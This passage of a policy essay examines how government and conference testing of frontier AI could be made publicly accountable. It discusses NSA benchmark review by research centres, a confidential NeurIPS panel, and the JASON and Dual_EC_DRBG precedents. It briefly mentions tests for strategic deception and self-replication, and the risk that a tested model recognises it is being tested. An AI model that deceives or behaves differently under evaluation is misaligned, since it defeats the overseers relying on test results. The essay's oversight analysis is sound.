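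Amodei proposed that a company could redact material from publication if it was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. He also admitted that Anthropic itself is still "choosing what to include and omit" in its own reports. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) took this as proof that a long report can be incomplete.

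Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". His post, quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*, does not mention publication. OpenAI could keep that promise and still retain the approval rights it had over METR's report in June.

The White House accord that six companies signed later in September concerns auditors and internal controls. Meeting its announced deadlines would not by itself make anything public. An auditor can report to a company's board without publishing its findings, unless a contract or a law such as Illinois's requires publication.

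Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei now wants embedded evaluators to be one of five elements of a law on frontier AI. Such a law could specify what evaluators may publish, so they would not have to negotiate this with each company they inspect.

### What could bind a government tester

Of these arrangements, only the reporting law for software flaws binds the government, and it does not apply to AI tests. The others could still be adapted for AI tests.

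The four levels and the exit clause are contract terms, and both CAISI and UK AISI test unreleased models under agreements with developers. Those agreements could require the purpose and dates of every test to become public when the developer releases the model. The requirement would have to bind officials as well as the company, because officials stopped CAISI's reports in June. But the two sides could change an agreement in private, as CAISI and its first partners have already done with theirs, and an outsider could not enforce it.

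An agency could easily adopt STREAM because it would need no new powers to do so. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 already gave many of the details listed in STREAM. Finding someone outside the agency to vouch for withheld material would be harder. Because adoption would be voluntary, the agency could also drop the standard later.

The companies' pledges don't bind officials, though they might reveal some government findings. An evaluator inside OpenAI could perhaps see which changes federal testers had asked for and whether the company made them. But a company could argue that those requests were confidential to a third party, one of Amodei's grounds for redaction. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that evaluators report very serious or unresolved concerns to a government body. This would give officials more information without requiring them to share it.

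A statute is therefore the strongest option, and the software-flaw reports show what it would need. It should require the agency to collect and report the figures, and to post them on its own website by a fixed date. The figures should include totals, such as the number of models tested, so that readers can interpret the number that raised concerns. The inspector general could check that the reports appear and that the figures are right.

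For each test, the law could require at least a public statement when the model is released, and make it normal practice to publish a summary that includes the scoring rule. Officials who published less than a summary would have to give a written reason. NNSA might often have one, while CAISI rarely would. Even the shortest statement should include what the test did not cover, to avoid false reassurance. A notice from the NSA might read, "We tested only this model's hacking ability, and this notice is not an approval."

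## Proposals for review by cleared or confidential experts

Readers can learn from a public notice what a secret test covered, but someone has to read the answer key to know whether it was right. Two proposals from 2026 would let qualified outsiders see secret material. One concerns the NSA's review of new models, and the other concerns research papers at a leading AI conference. Earlier reviews in nuclear weapons and cryptography suggest that outsiders can find serious errors this way, but that the agency under review can withhold their findings from the public or fail to act on them.

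### A separate tester for the NSA's benchmark

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo published on 9 October 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 has the NSA help write the classified benchmark and also lets the NSA's director decide which models meet it. If the NSA makes a mistake, no outside expert could notice. A harmless model might be delayed, or a dangerous one might go on sale without extra safeguards. Developers also cannot check that the NSA treats their competitors the same way, which gives them less reason to volunteer.

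Liu would give the testing to federally funded research and development centres. The government pays for these institutions, and a university or non-profit usually runs them. They have secure facilities and staff with clearances, and their agreements with the agencies that sponsor them limit the work they may do for anyone else. Liu suggests four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
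- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also helps run the VINCE platform for software flaws

The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) reproduces the full memo, which sets out five steps.

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmark, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns the work to a centre, and the developer gives the centre access under confidentiality rules.
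3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps full logs.
4. It sends its sponsor a classified report with its methods, its results and one of three verdicts for each standard: the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or the evidence is insufficient to tell.
5. The NSA Director reads the report and decides whether the model is covered.

The plan follows FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service's security and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk.

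Liu describes the centres as assessors of "evaluation standards", but in these steps they only test models against a benchmark that the agencies wrote. If the benchmark's answer key is wrong, a centre that applies it correctly will report a wrong result. Its testers would see the tasks and the logs, so they might notice correct answers being marked wrong, as OpenAI's engineers did when they audited SWE-bench Verified. But the plan does not require them to look for such faults, or require the NSA to correct any they find. The Defense Department could improve the plan with little effort by requiring each report to list suspected faults in the benchmark.

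### Cost and delay

Liu estimates that the testing would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. It would take 38 to 58 staff-years of technical work, less than 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the Defense Department to buy from such centres each year. Liu acknowledges that these are rough guesses. A one-year pilot would be cheaper.

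Liu prefers these centres to CAISI partly because CAISI may be too small to test enough models in 30 days. CAISI's record casts some doubt on this, since up to May 2026 it averaged about two evaluations a month, which is within Liu's range, on a much smaller budget. However, its evaluations may also have been smaller. Liu also argues, more convincingly, that the order keeps decisions among security agencies that work with highly classified material, and that these agencies are unlikely to hand the job to a civilian office.

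A research centre may find it harder to recruit staff than to raise money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way are the scarcest resource, and that they increasingly work in the private sector. The centre would have to compete with AI companies for the 20 to 30 testers Liu has in mind.

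Liu admits that adding an assessor takes time but does not estimate how much. If the Defense Department issued a new order for every model, paperwork could use up several of the 30 days. A standing order would avoid that. Liu also treats the 30 days as the assessment period, but the executive order offers the government 30 days with a model that is already covered. Testing to decide whether a model is covered might therefore have to begin earlier, which would require developers to agree to a longer wait.

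### Is a Defense Department centre independent of the NSA?

The centres would be largely independent of the developers. A developer could not reward a lenient report with more business, as it could with a private assessor it hired.

The four centres would be much less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would assign the work, pay for it and receive the reports. All four centres also have sponsors among the agencies that carry out the order. Liu sees these relationships as an advantage because the contracts already exist, and argues that the conflict of interest shrinks when someone outside the NSA director's office produces the evidence. That is probably true, because a director who wanted to ignore a report would have to overrule a written finding. But only officials would know that the director had done so, since the report is classified and the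 plan does not provide for a public version.

Two other proposals from the Federation of American Scientists would make testers more independent of the NSA. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new research centre. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Either institution could train people to check the NSA's work, but those people would still need the government's permission to see a classified benchmark.

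### Published criteria for trusted partners

The second half of Liu's plan would do more for public accountability, and it involves no secret material. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, take public comments, and publish criteria for the organisations that get early access to covered models. An applicant would have to show that:

- it does important work in critical infrastructure and has a specific use for the model;
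- it can keep the model secure;
- the public benefit is in proportion to its own commercial gain;
- it will log its use of the model.

Applicants that do business with the developer would be eligible, but they could not be chosen for that reason. Officials would reassess partners periodically. Liu estimates that writing the criteria would cost $2.5 million and maintaining them would cost less than $1 million a year.

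Liu cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative as a bad precedent. CISA set up this partnership with industry in 2021 without publishing clear criteria for joining. The first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisers later told the agency to explain how others could join.

The requirement about commercial gain would be hard to apply because nobody can measure either side of the comparison well, but a legal-software company like the one that gave evidence in Protect Democracy's lawsuit could tell that it probably did not qualify. Liu wanted the criteria in place before officials chose any partners. Officials had been sending developers partners' names since June, so the criteria would now have to apply to existing partners too.

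### A confidential panel for research papers

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) addresses a similar problem in academic publishing. It argues that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce, because companies withhold the prompts, scoring rules and model versions behind them. The paper asks NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, to stop accepting such claims on trust.

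The rule would cover papers arguing that a frontier model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately safeguarded. It would also cover any paper that reports a test of weapons knowledge, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the result. Reporting an ordinary benchmark score would not by itself bring a paper under the rule.

Authors would submit an inventory of their safety claims. For each claim, they would list the evidence a reviewer needs, the model version tested, the test conditions and the main uncertainties. They would also propose one of three disclosure levels, which reviewers could challenge.

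| Level | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no serious risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, all public | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | The evidence to a panel, and a summary with reasons for redactions to the public | A strong conclusion with stated limits |
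| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | A public statement of the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, and not a conclusion that a model is fit for release |

The restricted level is the paper's most useful idea for government testing. It lets authors keep information secret but stops them from using it as proof. For example, a developer could mention that NNSA had tested its model, but could not use results that no reviewer had seen to conclude that the model was safe.

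A panel of five to seven people serving three-year terms would review controlled evidence, taking at most five papers per conference during a pilot. A national AI institute, a private evaluator such as METR or an academic laboratory would host the material on secure computers. The host would know the authors' names, but the panel would receive the material without them. The panel would then write a statement of 200 to 500 words to appear with the paper, giving its view of the claims, any caveats, the name of the host and any members who had recused themselves.

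### What the panel might miss

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented paper claiming that a model's help with weapons stayed below a set level on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel finds the claim adequately supported, with three caveats. The grading model disagreed with human judges on about 8% of a sample. The test did not let the tested model work as an agent with tools. Nobody had checked whether that model recognised that it was being tested.

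These warnings are valuable, and readers would get them without seeing a dangerous prompt. But the statement omits how close the model came to the threshold. An 8% disagreement could reverse the conclusion if the model was just below the threshold, but it matters little if the model was far below.

The panel would also have little time, an estimated 40 to 60 hours per paper for all members combined. Even 60 hours would allow only 90 seconds for each of the 2,400 prompts, leaving none for the scoring rules or the code. By comparison, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 programming problems. The panel could probably catch a missing control or an overstated conclusion, but it would have to check a sample of the answer key for errors rather than the whole key.

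The invented paper happens to show why public evidence is better when it is safe to publish. One of its public claims describes a rise in the refusal rate from 71% to 94% as a reduction. Any reader can spot that error, but only the panel could spot a similar one in the confidential material.

### Capture and leaks

Panel members might come to favour the companies they review, since few people have the right expertise and many of them have worked with AI developers. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that this risk is real and would exclude people who work for developers, except as non-voting advisers. Members would stand aside if they had written a paper with any of the authors in the past five years, had received money from the authors' organisation in the past two, or owned shares in it or had close family there.

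These rules don't cover an important conflict of interest. Staff of national AI institutes could sit on the panel, and a reviewer from UK AISI could satisfy every rule but still worry that, after a harsh statement about a company's paper, the company would deny their colleagues access to its next model. The panel could address this by having institute staff recuse themselves when their employer tests the company's models.

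The safeguards against leaks are mostly practical. Panel members would sign confidentiality agreements, read the material on the host's systems and keep no copies, and the host would log their access. This would make a leak less likely and easier to trace. Authors could use the restricted level for anything too dangerous to show even to the panel, but they would then have to make a weaker claim.

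A larger limitation is that NeurIPS can only set rules for papers submitted to it. A developer could put the same claim in a system card, and the NSA does not need to publish a paper at all. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review. That may be enough of an incentive for a company's best research, but it gives little leverage over a government agency, which would have to adopt the method by choice or because Congress required it.

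### How JASON reviewed the ageing of plutonium

Scientists have reviewed classified government research for decades. JASON, a group founded in 1960, does most of its work in summer studies for agencies such as the Defense Department and NNSA, and about half its reports are unclassified, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*. JASON's plutonium studies show that such review depends heavily on how much time reviewers get and who controls publication.

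Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium in a nuclear weapon's core, called a pit. In 2006 JASON examined how two weapons laboratories had estimated the lifetimes of pits and concluded, in a public summary of its classified report, that most types would last at least 100 years. NNSA described this examination as peer review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* said the finding should change the government's plans but probably would not. That prediction was too pessimistic, since Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal* credits the review with reducing the pressure to restart large-scale pit production for some time.

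JASON has also contradicted the agency that paid it. Physics Today's *JASON advisers say nuclear arsenal is good to go for decades* (2009) reported that JASON, in an unclassified summary, had rejected NNSA's main argument for designing replacement warheads. JASON's reports carry the address of MITRE, the contractor that runs one of the four centres. This is encouraging for Liu's plan because it suggests that scientists can work through a government contractor and still deliver unwelcome findings.

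JASON did less well when it had little time. In 2018 a Senate committee asked for a new study of plutonium pits, which was too broad for one summer, according to NNSA's cover letter to JASON's *Pit Aging* (2019). In 2019 JASON instead wrote a short letter urging the government to restart pit production quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* called the letter "conclusory". NNSA nevertheless used it to help justify its production plans (Liang, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*, 2026). A rushed review of an AI model could likewise lend authority to a decision that has little evidence behind it.

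JASON finished the full study in March 2026. When the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, requested the unclassified summary, NNSA sent a copy of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) with all the findings blacked out. NNSA cited Exemption 5, the same protection for internal deliberations that the White House cyber office later claimed for the AI review framework. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), Dylan Spaulding asked whether the agency was suppressing science that conflicted with its programme while seeking money from Congress.

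NNSA released the summary on 7 August, about three weeks after that complaint. JASON had found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not cast doubt on present weapons performance. It still recommended building the capacity to make pits in case problems appeared later. Both sides of the production debate could therefore cite the summary, and NNSA has not shown that releasing it did any harm. The full report remains secret, so nobody outside government can compare the two.

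### A flaw that outsiders found and NIST ignored

Cryptographers had a very different experience with Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers. Anyone who can predict the random numbers used in encryption can work out the keys that protect a message. The NSA supplied the method as part of standards it wrote with NIST, according to *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (Kelsey, 2014).

The proposed standard was public, so anyone could examine it. The cr.yp.to blog (2014) recounts that two independent studies in early 2006 showed that its output was not random enough. NIST approved it anyway. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described a more serious problem, which was that whoever had chosen the standard's constants could have built in a secret way to predict its output.

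The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number *s* that changes at each step. It publishes most of the digits of *s*Q and uses *s*P to calculate the next secret number. Someone who chose the points so that P = *d*Q and kept *d* could multiply the output *s*Q by *d* to get *s*P, and so learn the next secret number and everything the generator would produce from then on. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

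NIST told people to stop using the method only in 2013, after press reports based on leaked documents suggested that the weakness was deliberate. It then asked its outside advisers to investigate. They recruited a panel of experts, who received briefings in May 2014 and submitted individual reports in June, according to Kelsey (2015). The advisers published their conclusions in July.

The reviewers blamed a lack of expertise within NIST and too much trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014). NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology concluded that NIST could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it (*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, 2014, quoted in Laurie, *VCAT report on NIST's process review*, 2014). By October, NIST had removed the method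 from its draft standard (NIST, 2014). It also put the experts' individual reports and its briefings to them online (NIST, *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*).

The episode points to a risk in Liu's plan. NIST was a separate agency with a duty to judge the standard, yet it deferred to the NSA, and a research centre with long-standing ties to the security agencies might do so too. The NSA has less of an obvious reason to plant a flaw in an AI benchmark than in other people's encryption, so an honest mistake is more likely. Outside cryptographers found the flaws in Dual_EC_DRBG because they could read it, but uncleared researchers cannot read the benchmark to check for mistakes.

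Publication was not enough either. NIST issued its warning seven years after the first studies, when the matter had become a public scandal. If a cleared reviewer had made the same discovery in a classified report, officials could have ignored it for longer, because the public would not have known about the problem.

### Making confidential review answerable to the public

Cleared reviewers could find a wrong answer key, a safeguard testers forgot to switch off, or a threshold the evidence does not support. For nuclear knowledge, there may be no other way to catch such errors. But the public could not learn from a classified report whether officials corrected the test, delayed the model or treated one company better than another. People who distrust the NSA's judgment would also have to rely on reviewers whose work they could not check.

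Congress could avoid the worst of these problems by requiring an office outside the Defense Department to choose the reviewers, who would examine the benchmark itself every year and have enough time to check a proper sample of the tasks. Most models would then need only a quick check that the NSA had applied the benchmark correctly.

The reviewers' job should include writing an unclassified statement, similar to the one Vishwarupe and colleagues propose. The NSA could remove classified passages but not conclusions it disliked, and it would have to publish the rest within 60 days. The law should rule out Exemption 5 for this statement, so that the NSA could not black it out as NNSA did with JASON's summary. The NSA should also have to answer every finding in writing. It could keep the details classified and still publish how many faults the reviewers reported, how many it had corrected and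 how many it disputed.
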